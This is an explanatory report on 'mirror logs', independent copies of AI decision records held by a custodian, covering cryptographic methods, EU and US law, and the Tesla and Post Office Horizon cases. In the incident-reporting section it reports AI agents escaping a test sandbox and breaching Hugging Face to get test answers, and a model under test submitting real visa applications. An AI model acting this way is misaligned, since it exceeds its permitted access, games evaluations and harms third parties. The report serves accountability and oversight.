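# External mirror logs of AI decisions held by an independent authority

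## What a mirror log is and where the idea comes from

A mirror log is a second copy of an AI system's decision records, held by a body independent of the organisation running the system. When someone challenges a decision, the mirror log lets a court or regulator compare the record the organisation now produces with the copy it lodged at the time of the decision.

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan application, and the applicant disputes the refusal a year later. By then the bank may have replaced the model, and the loan officer may have left. The only record is in a database that the bank's own staff can edit. The bank prints out the entry, which may well be accurate, but neither the applicant nor a judge can tell whether someone altered it after the complaint.

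Even a bank with nothing to hide can have trouble reconstructing how its AI system produced a piece of advice. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers customers' mortgage questions. Months after the chatbot goes live, a customer complains that they followed its guidance, but the bank's underwriters then called the recommended mortgage unsuitable. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was running, with what instructions and settings, and who had approved it. Ojewale and colleagues point out that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

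The *operator* is the organisation that runs the AI system and produces the original log, which in the loan case is the bank. Some laws separate the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Here the bank is the deployer, and a software vendor may be the provider. A *decision record* contains the time, system version, input and output of one decision, and any human action taken on it. The record of the refused loan might contain the time (10:42 on 14 March), version 3.1 of the scoring model, the applicant's income and debts, the refusal, and the fact that a loan officer confirmed it unchanged. The operator's own set of records is the *primary log*. The *mirror log* is a parallel copy of those records, or of an agreed part of them, kept outside the operator's control. The *custodian* is the independent body that holds the mirror log, and it could be a regulator,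 a court-supervised body or a licensed trustee.

The second copy is meant to show whether the bank has failed to make a record, altered one, deleted one, or falsely denied that one existed.

Alteration is the easiest to catch, because the bank's version no longer matches the custodian's copy from March. Deletion leaves an entry in the mirror log with no match in the bank's database. The mirror log also exposes a false denial, provided the custodian can prove the entry came from the bank. A record the bank never made is harder to catch, because there was nothing to copy. The mirror log then helps only if something else proves that a decision took place. For example, an applicant may still have a refusal letter dated 14 March that has no entry in the mirror log. The bank could write the missing entry now, but it could not pass it off as a year old.

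A mirror log copies any errors in the original log. If the bank's system recorded the wrong income in March, both logs contain that error.

### Hashes and signatures

Most designs use two pieces of cryptography. The simpler one is the *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, and any change to the data gives a different one. With a good cryptographic hash, nobody has a practical way to construct other data that match. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. A 200-page loan file also produces a string of 64 characters.

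Suppose that in March the bank sends the custodian only the hash of the refusal record. A year later the bank produces the record in court, and the custodian runs it through the same function. If somebody has changed the applicant's income from 31,000 to 13,000, the hashes won't match. The mismatch proves that the record has changed, but it doesn't show which field changed or what its original value was. A log with this property is *tamper-evident*, meaning that a later change or deletion can be detected, even if it isn't prevented.

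Who holds the hashes matters, because an operator with full control of a log can edit an entry, recompute the hashes and end up with a log that looks consistent. Ojewale and colleagues built an open-source logging library that stores a SHA-256 hash with each entry. They suggest strengthening such files by anchoring them to an external timestamping service, which stops the operator from rebuilding the log unnoticed.

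A *digital signature* ties data to whoever signed them. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature for a particular piece of data, and anyone with the linked public key can check it. If the data change, the check fails. A bank that signs each record before sending it can't later claim that the custodian made the record up, unless it also claims that someone else got hold of its private key. A signature alone doesn't prove when the bank signed, so the custodian issues a *receipt*, a signed statement that it received a given record or hash at a given time. The receipt also protects an honest bank if the custodian loses the file.

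A bare hash can reveal the data behind it. If a record contains only the word "granted" or "refused", anyone with the hash can hash both words and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to mix a secret random value into the data before hashing. The result is one kind of *commitment*, a hash or similar value that the operator gives the custodian so that someone can check the data later without seeing them now. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) compares a commitment to a sealed envelope. Whoever holds the envelope learns nothing about the contents, and the operator can't swap them afterwards. To open it, the operator hands over the original data and an "opening key", which in this example is the secret random value. The paper puts a typical commitment at 128 or 256 bytes, however large the original data.

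### Three basic forms

In the fullest kind of mirror log, the custodian holds a complete copy. The bank sends every decision record to the custodian, who can read it without asking the bank. A sealed vault keeps the records on the bank's side, in storage that the bank can add to but can't alter or erase, and the custodian controls who opens it. With a commitment only, the records stay in the bank's systems and the custodian receives just their fingerprints. This reveals the least to the custodian, but it also provides the weakest evidence, because the custodian can show that a record has changed or disappeared but can't supply the original. Calling this a copy is a slight stretch, but it counts as a mirror log because the bank still gives up something it can't take back.

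### How the idea developed

The mirror log appears to have no single founding text. The idea draws on several lines of work, most of which addressed what to record but not who should hold the records. No general AI law appears to require operators to give an outsider a second copy of their logs, even where the law requires them to keep logs.

Kroll and colleagues came close to the idea of a mirror log in February 2017. They examined how a government agency or a company could prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without publishing the rule. They saw little help in ordinary logs, because a log is a file like any other and someone can rewrite it to show events that never happened. They noted that organisations therefore often restrict access to sensitive logs or send them to separate remote systems. Sending a log to a remote system puts it in a second location, but that system can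 belong to the same organisation.

Their own proposal goes further. Before or as it decides, the agency makes separate commitments to its decision policy, the data about the person, and the outcome. It publishes these in a newspaper or an official gazette, or sends them to an oversight body. It can then add a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. The proof shows that the committed policy, applied to the committed data, gives the committed outcome. If the person later goes to court, the judge can order the agency to open the commitments and can check that nothing has changed. This is effectively a commitment-only mirror log, because the agency sends out the commitments but keeps the records itself.

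Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that an agency can commit to gibberish, or destroy the key needed to open the commitment. Everyone will then know that the agency misbehaved, but not how. They suggest that an oversight authority might punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file, much as a court may when a party destroys evidence. In the loan case, that could win the applicant the dispute, but it would not establish why the bank refused the loan.

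A month later the AI company DeepMind, which processed patient data for British hospitals, announced a plan to keep a ledger that hospitals or national bodies would verify. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) explained that DeepMind's systems would add an entry each time they touched a piece of data and give the reason, for example that a blood test had gone through the health service's algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury. Nobody could erase an entry, and each new hash would cover all the earlier entries, so altering an old one would change the hashes that followed it. Hospital staff would search the ledger in real time and set alarms for unusual uses. A hospital is not an ideal watchdog over a company whose services it buys, and the entries would record uses of data rather than an AI system's decisions.

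Suleyman and Laurie wrote that "the concept falls apart" if software can access data without leaving an entry. Hashing cannot fix that, and they expected to need mathematical proofs about the software as well as expert audits of the code and the data centre. DeepMind Health (2017), replying to its independent reviewers, promised the first steps for later that year, including a log of every access to stored patient data by people or machines. According to Royal Free London, DeepMind's partner hospital trust, it was announced in November 2018 that the team behind Streams, the app at the centre of DeepMind's hospital work, would move to Google Health UK. It is unclear whether the full ledger ever went into service.

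Robotics researchers used a different model, the flight recorder. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor readings and relevant internal states. In a blog post about the paper, *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2017) argued that nobody could properly investigate a robot accident without such a device. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) discussed the proposal as a tool for accident investigators but did not settle what the box must record, over what period, or how to protect privacy.

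The ethical black box travels with the machine and, unlike with a mirror log, no outside body keeps a copy. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, describe a later version as a rugged unit with limited storage, in which new records overwrite old ones. They mention that an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's as little as 30 seconds. Keeping only recent data works for crashes, which people notice at once, but would be useless to a loan applicant who complains a year later.

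*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for comment. The draft still lets new records overwrite old ones. It protects each record with a checksum from a non-cryptographic hash function, which can catch accidental corruption but not forgery, because a forger can recalculate the checksum. The field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional. Two features carry over to a mirror log. Data flow only from the robot into the box, so the recorder can't interfere with the system it records. The software may also run as a separate process across a network, which leaves room for an outside host, although Winfield and colleagues also want the robot's designers and operators to use the data for debugging.

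In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues group the flight recorder and Verifiable Data Audit as audit trails. They define an audit trail as a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing. AI had no established standards for such trails, unlike nuclear power and other industries with functional safety rules, and they called on standards bodies to write some for safety-critical uses. They expected outside auditors and regulators to rely on these trails, but their discussion doesn't propose that anyone outside the operator should keep them.

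Cobbe, Lee and Singh's *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) focuses less on the log of a single system than on the process around it. It borrows from English administrative law, under which judges review the whole process, from before a decision is made through to its consequences. For the refused loan, the relevant records would include why the bank commissioned the system, how it chose the training data and what staff did with the output. Such records are sometimes never made because people don't realise that the organisational side of a decision matters, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". They also warn that too much information can make a process harder to understand, which is a reason to hesitate before copying everything to a custodian. The records are meant to let courts, regulators and other outsiders review what happened, but the paper's definition of reviewability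 doesn't include giving an outsider a copy in advance.

Outside review of a company's records is different from outside custody of them. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reported that the researcher Deb Raji had proposed giving certified independent auditors access to company data through a regulator. Under that scheme, an auditor who arrives after a complaint sees the data the company holds at that point, including any changes it has made since the decision.

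The 2026 proposal by Ojewale and colleagues includes an outside holder, but only as one option among several. Their audit trail is primarily something an organisation builds into its own development and operations. But where a model passes through several companies that are reluctant to share their raw logs with each other, they suggest that a "neutral party" could run a ledger collecting events from all of them. They suggest this because responsibility is hard to trace along a supply chain. The ledger would cover training runs, approvals and configuration changes as well as individual outputs.

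## Who controls AI logs today, and where that has failed

Laws on AI logs leave them with the companies that build or use the systems. An authority can ask to see a log, and some companies must report serious incidents, but neither rule places a copy outside the company's control before a dispute begins.

### The EU AI Act

The logging rules in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cover "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used for hiring, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. The category also includes some AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

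Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The log must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and who checked the result. If a search finds no match, the log need not include the image. Article 12 has no such list for loan-scoring models, so a bank could plausibly argue that it complied without storing each applicant's income. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, should supply some of the missing detail.

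Article 19, in the text that activeMind.legal publishes, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, but only if the logs are "under their control". Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, with the same limit. Who keeps the log therefore depends on the technical set-up. The bank has the log if it runs the model on its own servers, but if the software vendor hosts the model, the vendor may have most of the log and the bank very little. The vendor's log is outside the bank's control, so it partly serves as a mirror log, but the vendor wants to keep the bank as a customer and may be a defendant in the same case.

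A log kept for only six months will be gone by the time someone complains after a year. The loan applicant's log may still exist, because financial institutions must keep logs with the documents that financial services law already makes them keep, and that law may set a longer period. A rejected job applicant has less protection, because the employer could delete its CV-screening system's log in the seventh month unless another law forbade it or a regulator successfully argued that six months was too short for hiring.

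Article 21, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the automatic logs on reasoned request, again only as far as the provider controls them. Article 26 also requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities. Both provisions depend on the authority already having some reason to look. If the authority asks a year after the loan decision, it receives the log as it stands that day and has no earlier version to compare it with.

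These articles don't require a company to lodge a copy of its log, or even a hash of it, with anyone else, or to make the log tamper-evident. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts at interference by unauthorised third parties, but that doesn't cover the bank's own database administrator, who works for the bank and has authorised access.

In a post on the Commission's Futurium discussion site, *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, the maker of a logging tool called Vaara argues that an outsider examining a log in a dispute has to ask "can I believe this one without believing you". A longer or more detailed log doesn't answer that question. The post proposes that the system sign a receipt for each action, in a published format that anyone can check with independent software.

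This would be an improvement, but the post goes too far in concluding that the Act already calls for such records, because Article 12 doesn't require them. Signatures also have the same weakness as hashes that never leave the company, because whoever holds the signing key and the only copy of the log can replace the whole sequence.

None of these duties binds the bank yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For the uses that the Act lists directly, which the National Law Review confirms include credit assessment, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26. The consolidated text in Eduverse's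 *Obligations of providers and deployers* still requires providers to keep the logs "when under their control".

Two other parts of the amendment affect logs. The first clarifies a grace period for systems on the market before the new dates. Companies can keep selling and using the same type and model without new obligations until its design changes significantly. A bank that adopts such a scoring model in November 2027 and keeps its design unchanged could use it for years without the Act's logging duties. The second allows the Commission to limit certain duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in regulated products where product-safety law gives equal or better protection. Those articles include the provider's logging duties but not the deployer's. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

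### Incident reports in the United States

The main American state laws on advanced AI focus on incidents rather than logs. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) describes three of them, California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315. All three require developers of frontier models, the most capable kind, to report certain safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish the safety standards they follow. The laws concern possible catastrophes and apply to the companies that develop the models, so they don't cover a bank that uses a model to refuse someone a loan.

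The threshold for a report is high. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically and divide it into four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

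An incident in July 2026 showed how much this leaves out. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in an environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena thought the laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the breach. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation either.

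A compulsory report may need to contain little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena.

The state laws require a developer to report an incident, but they don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. LaRoche calls this a forensic gap. A developer could file its summary on time and let the detailed records expire on their usual schedule without breaking the reporting rule.

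Arnold and Llerena's questions about the Hugging Face breach show why the gap matters. They ask what instructions and incentives the agents had, how hard it was to escape from the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. Most of the answers, if they exist, are in OpenAI's records. Hugging Face presumably has records that OpenAI can't edit, since it detected the intrusion. But those would start when the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, and wouldn't include the agents' instructions or their earlier steps inside OpenAI.

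GovAI recommends specifying what data frontier developers must preserve and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. This would close much of the gap that LaRoche identifies. But if the evidence stays with the developer, a preservation duty makes deletion unlawful without making it detectable. An investigator who finds no record of a warning can't tell whether the developer deleted the record or never made one.

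Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the audit results. These rules preserve the auditor's findings, not the system's logs. An annual auditor can check whether the developer is following its safety procedures and might well notice that it keeps poor records, but has no earlier copy of those records to compare them with.

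California has been deciding who may do such audits. LaRoche reported in September that the state legislature had passed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, in August. By late October the Transparency Coalition, which had supplied experts to testify on the bills, counted both as enacted. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations. As the coalition describes them, neither measure gives auditors or verification organisations a standing copy of anyone's logs. The measures could still help the state set up a mirror log later, because registering and supervising auditors requires some of the same administrative systems as licensing a custodian.

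The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, has drawn a similar criticism from the accounting world. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls it a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and "contemporaneous records", meaning records made at the time of the event. A mirror log adds proof that the records date from that time.

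*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one online. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for doing so. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Prompt disclosure is useful, but the company still writes the account. The State Department could presumably check Anthropic's account against the forms it had received, but a mistake that an AI system makes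 inside one company leaves no such record elsewhere.

### The Justice Department's memorandum

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance for federal prosecutors assessing how well a company prevents and detects crime involving AI. The department calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term a presidential order of September 2026 prescribes for official communications. Despite the name, the definition is broad enough to include ordinary business software that makes predictions or recommendations.

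*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that prosecutors should consider whether the records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI system did, and of what the people around it ordered, decided and did, including any warnings. This is unusually close to the purpose of a mirror log. Robinson gives the example of an AI agent that changes the price in a supplier contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, without any action by an employee. If the deal later leads to a federal investigation, prosecutors will want to know the agent's instructions as well as its actions.

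The memorandum's sample questions for prosecutors include whether independent personnel can rebuild an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Prosecutors should also examine whether it was reasonable, given the risks, to choose "zero data retention", under which the AI model's vendor doesn't store prompts and outputs. Companies often have good reasons for choosing it, including data protection law, but without the vendor's copy, the customer's own log may be the only record.

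All this puts pressure on companies but places no duty on them. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the memorandum's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular recordkeeping procedure. Prosecutors may give a company with poor records less credit for its compliance programme, which can influence whether they bring charges. This gives companies an incentive to keep logs, and perhaps to make them convincing. A company that had lodged hashes with an outsider would have a much better answer to the question about a "reliable account", but a company that expects its records to be embarrassing has the least reason to do this voluntarily.

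### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit in federal court in Miami, the two sides fought for years over data that the car had sent to Tesla. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

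According to the plaintiffs' evidence at trial, the car bundled its crash data into a file within minutes, uploaded the file to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The file contained data from the Autopilot system, so it was the closest thing to a record of the system's decisions in the seconds before impact. Tesla, the system's provider, then had the only copy that anyone could easily read. A police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre but got no usable data. When the plaintiffs asked for the crash file during the lawsuit, Tesla said it didn't have it.

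The plaintiffs' experts eventually recovered the deleted data from the car's computer, along with traces showing that the upload had reached Tesla. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. Its lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy and denied that it had hidden anything, but the plaintiffs thought its conduct was much worse than that. The verdict concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings to drivers, so it did not settle how the file went missing.

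An outside copy would have made that argument unnecessary. If the car, or Tesla's server on receiving the upload, had automatically sent the file to a custodian, the investigator could have asked the custodian in 2019 whether it had a file for the crash, and obtained a copy. Nobody would have needed a specialist to recover deleted data from the damaged car's computer, which most injured people could not arrange.

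Even a hash would have been enough in this case. The custodian's receipt would have shown that Tesla had received a particular file minutes after the crash. A judge could have ordered Tesla to search until it found the file, and then checked it against the hash. But if Tesla really had lost the data, only a full copy would have replaced it.

How crash data reaches the custodian also matters. Forwarding it from Tesla's server would have protected the plaintiffs against accidental mishandling, which is what Tesla says happened, but less well against deliberate concealment, because the manufacturer runs the server and could block the transfer. A direct connection from the car is harder to block unnoticed, though the manufacturer also writes the car's software. Proposals for an independent vehicle data trustee, which would hold such data for several parties, address the same risk. No route helps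 if the crash destroys the car's connection before it sends anything.

An outside copy of the crash data would not have settled who was to blame, because both sides could make their case from the same undisputed data. The plaintiffs argued from the recovered data that Autopilot had detected the obstacle ahead and failed to act. Tesla stressed that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The jury also had to judge whether Tesla had let drivers believe that Autopilot could do more than it could. The evidence for that was mostly in Tesla's design choices and public statements, which would not be in a crash file.

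### The Post Office Horizon cases

The British Post Office scandal is useful evidence about mirror logs because the Post Office, which brought the prosecutions, and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled the data that the accused needed. Horizon, the software involved, was a conventional accounting system rather than AI, and Fujitsu supplied and ran it for the Post Office.

Subpostmasters ran local branches as independent businesses, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. From about 1999, its Horizon computer system recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. When the actual cash fell short, the Post Office often demanded the difference and in many cases prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. In England and Wales it could bring these prosecutions itself, so it was the investigator and prosecutor as well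 as the supposed victim. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which the accused had little means of producing.

In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, in December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs in the system had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. In *Hamilton v Post Office*, in April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew.

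A mirror log looks most obviously useful for detecting remote changes. If each branch had sent a custodian a copy of every transaction as the clerk entered it, a change Fujitsu later made to the central data would have appeared as a difference between the two logs. The subpostmaster could have pointed to an entry in the Post Office's log that was missing from the custodian's.

Comparing a log with its external copy can only reveal changes made after the copy was taken. The evidence in *Bates* showed that, in the early version of Horizon, Fujitsu could insert transactions through a branch's own counter system, which made them look like the branch's work. The custodian would have received such an entry like any other, and the two logs would have matched. Exposing it would also have required reliable proof of who made each entry, such as a signature using a key that only the subpostmaster held.

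Horizon had a second store of data, an archive of branch transactions kept by Fujitsu. The Post Office could ask for extracts, but its contract limited how many it could request before paying extra. The Court of Appeal described cases in which the Post Office had prosecuted without obtaining this data. Subpostmasters had no direct access to the archive. They had to ask the Post Office, which was accusing them, and it had to request the data from Fujitsu, whose system was under suspicion.

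An independent custodian would probably have made the most difference at this point. If the accused had had a right to their own branch's records, they could have taken them to an expert before trial without depending on the Post Office's budget or goodwill. A custodian handling disputes from many branches might also have noticed how similar they were. Many subpostmasters later testified that Post Office helpline staff had told them nobody else was having such problems.

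For the bugs, by contrast, a mirror log could even have done harm. One bug described in *Bates* is named after the Dalmellington branch in Scotland, where a member of staff recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash in 2015. The screen didn't clear, and as the user pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the same cash four times. The branch's records showed that it had received £32,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short. A custodian's copy would have contained the same four entries. A prosecutor could then have told the court that an independent body held identical records, and a jury might have found the false figure more convincing. An expert with the full data might have spotted four identical deliveries in a row, but a record from outside Horizon, such as the paperwork for the one real delivery, would have settled the point.

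Some of the most important evidence in the *Bates* litigation was Fujitsu's log of known errors in Horizon, which the Post Office resisted disclosing. A mirror log that covered only transactions would have missed it. Copying the error log as well could have been automated, because Fujitsu's staff wrote the entries in a database.

Minutes of meetings are harder to capture. In August 2013, the barrister Simon Clarke warned the Post Office about its duty to record and keep material from its new weekly calls on Horizon's problems, in advice that the Court of Appeal later quoted. He had learned of an instruction to shred the minutes. In separate written advice a few weeks earlier, Clarke had warned that the Post Office's key witness, a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence in prosecutions, had not disclosed bugs he knew about. The Post Office went on defending Horizon in court until 2019.

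## What is recorded and how much of it is copied

A custodian's copy is only as useful as the original record. If the bank's system stores only "refused, 14 March", the applicant can't learn the reason for the refusal from even a perfect copy.

### The contents of a decision record

The table below gives a fuller record of the loan refusal, using invented figures. Several of its fields come from two proposed formats for logging AI agents. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) describes a format for records that an independent "Evidence Custodian" holds. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes a more general format that any operator could use for its own log.

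| Field | Entry for the refused loan | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | Entry 871,204 of 14 March | Whether neighbouring entries are missing |
| Times | Decision 10:42:07, capture 10:42:07, custodian's receipt 10:42:09 | Whether the bank wrote the record later |
| System version | Scoring model 3.1, credit policy 12, pass mark 600 | Which rules applied that day |
| Input | Income 31,000, debts 14,500, credit report of 10:41 | Whether the bank had the right data |
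| Output | Score 571, refused, debts too high for income | Whether the result follows from the input |
| Human action | Officer 4471 confirmed at 11:05, no change | Whether anyone reviewed the refusal |
| Links | Application number, refusal letter number | Whether the record matches the applicant's papers |
| Signature | Made with the bank's private key | Whether the record came from the bank |

Emirdag's format has separate fields for when the action finished, when the operator's software captured it and when the custodian admitted the record. Only the custodian's time is independent evidence, because the operator supplies the other two. But if a bank lodged its March record in November, the gap between the dates would be obvious.

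The loan officer confirmed the refusal at 11:05, after the custodian had received the record. Nobody should be able to edit that copy, so the bank has to send a second record that refers back to the original. Sharif's format has an optional field for human involvement, which includes the person's pseudonym, their reason and what the system would otherwise have done. The field is meant for cases where someone intervened or overrode the system. It might therefore not record that an officer glances at every refusal and lets it stand, although a court may well want to know about that habit.

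The bank could change its rules without changing the version number. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that checks requests to an AI system against a written policy. The prototype hashes the policy's source text and runs the policy from that same text, so the calling software can't mislabel the policy. It takes the model's identity, the user's identity and the time from the calling software without verifying them.

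An investigator who has the model file, the settings and the input could rerun a conventional scoring model and should get 571 again. A language model may give a different answer each time, so a chatbot's record has to include the answer it gave.

Emirdag and Sharif both record a SHA-256 hash of the raw input instead of the input itself. Emirdag also allows a readable summary, but doesn't require one. A custodian could therefore hold a valid record of the refusal without knowing the applicant's income, and would need the bank or the applicant to supply the figure. This has privacy advantages, but even a complete record in one of these formats may be closer to a cryptographic commitment than to a copy.

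An operator also has to decide which events to record. Emirdag's draft requires exactly one record for each "material action", which covers moving money, making or changing a contract, using regulated data, making a decision that materially affects a person, and changing an outside system in a way that is hard to undo. Its list of named types includes credit decisions.

### What AI agents add

A scoring model produces one result. If the bank replaces it with an AI agent, the agent might fetch a credit report, look through the applicant's account, decide, and send the letter. An investigator then needs a record of every tool call, meaning each time the agent used another program. For each call, Emirdag's format stores the tool, the time, hashes of the input and output, and whether the call could change anything. Sharif's format logs the call and the response separately, so a call that never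 got a response still leaves an entry.

The log also has to show what the agent was allowed to do. Permissions can change while an agent works, for instance when an employee approves an extra step. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a separate record for each such change, including approvals, restrictions, withdrawals and expiries. An auditor can read these records in order to see what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. In the loan case, they could show that the agent had permission to recommend a refusal but not to send one.

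Authority often passes through several people or agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the example of a person who delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to another agent, which calls a tool that calls yet another agent. According to Tallam, existing access-control systems typically keep only the most recent caller in this chain. A log that did the same would show which agent requested the credit report but not which employee started the process.

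When the chain crosses company boundaries, no single operator has a complete record. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To find out which agent went wrong, an auditor needs records from all three companies. The proposal attaches a shared trace identifier to every request so that an auditor can match these records. Besides permission changes, the companies would record conversations with the user, actions, and delegations between agents.

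Each outside service would record the request it received, not the agent's account of it. Even for a simple loan, if the credit reference agency logged a request from the bank at 10:41, the bank could hardly claim that it never processed the application. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among everyone involved.

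A log of actions alone would miss most refusals. An August 2026 draft in the archive of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) recommends instead recording the decision to allow or deny an action, because a denied action never happens and so generates no entry. For example, a bank that logged only the loans it paid out would have no record of the applicants it refused.

### Standards in progress

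ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard closest to completion. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. ISO/IEC has since moved it to the final-draft stage, the last before publication. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), already lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and shows that the European version is also a final draft.

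ISO/IEC 24970 describes general logging capabilities and requirements, and an information model for the events. A separate European draft, EN 18229-1, may matter more for the EU AI Act. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, explains that this draft is the logging standard intended for harmonisation under the Act, and that it refers to ISO/IEC 24970. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. EN 18229-1 includes using risk management to choose which events to log, so two banks could reasonably keep different records.

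The IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, is at a much earlier stage with AI agents. Emirdag, Sharif, and Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted individual drafts, which anyone can do. These drafts don't have the IETF's endorsement and expire after six months unless replaced. Emirdag's April draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's September version lasts until March 2027. According to Shaw's *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), Sharif's draft had reached revision 11 by November. By then it required a record before any high-risk or denied action and included signed statements of completeness.

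In May 2026, a proposal called *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF for a meeting to form a working group on the subject. The IETF declined on 6 July, according to its history of the request. Shaw wrote in November that AUDIT was still not a working group.

SCITT, the framework that Emirdag adapts, is further along than the rest of this work. It lets a company register signed statements with an independent service and get receipts for them. Another IETF draft, on signed permits for agents, cites the SCITT architecture as RFC 9943, which means the architecture has been published in the IETF's permanent document series. SCITT could be used to lodge records with a custodian, but it was designed for supply chains and doesn't specify what a record of a loan decision should contain.

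### Where to take the copy

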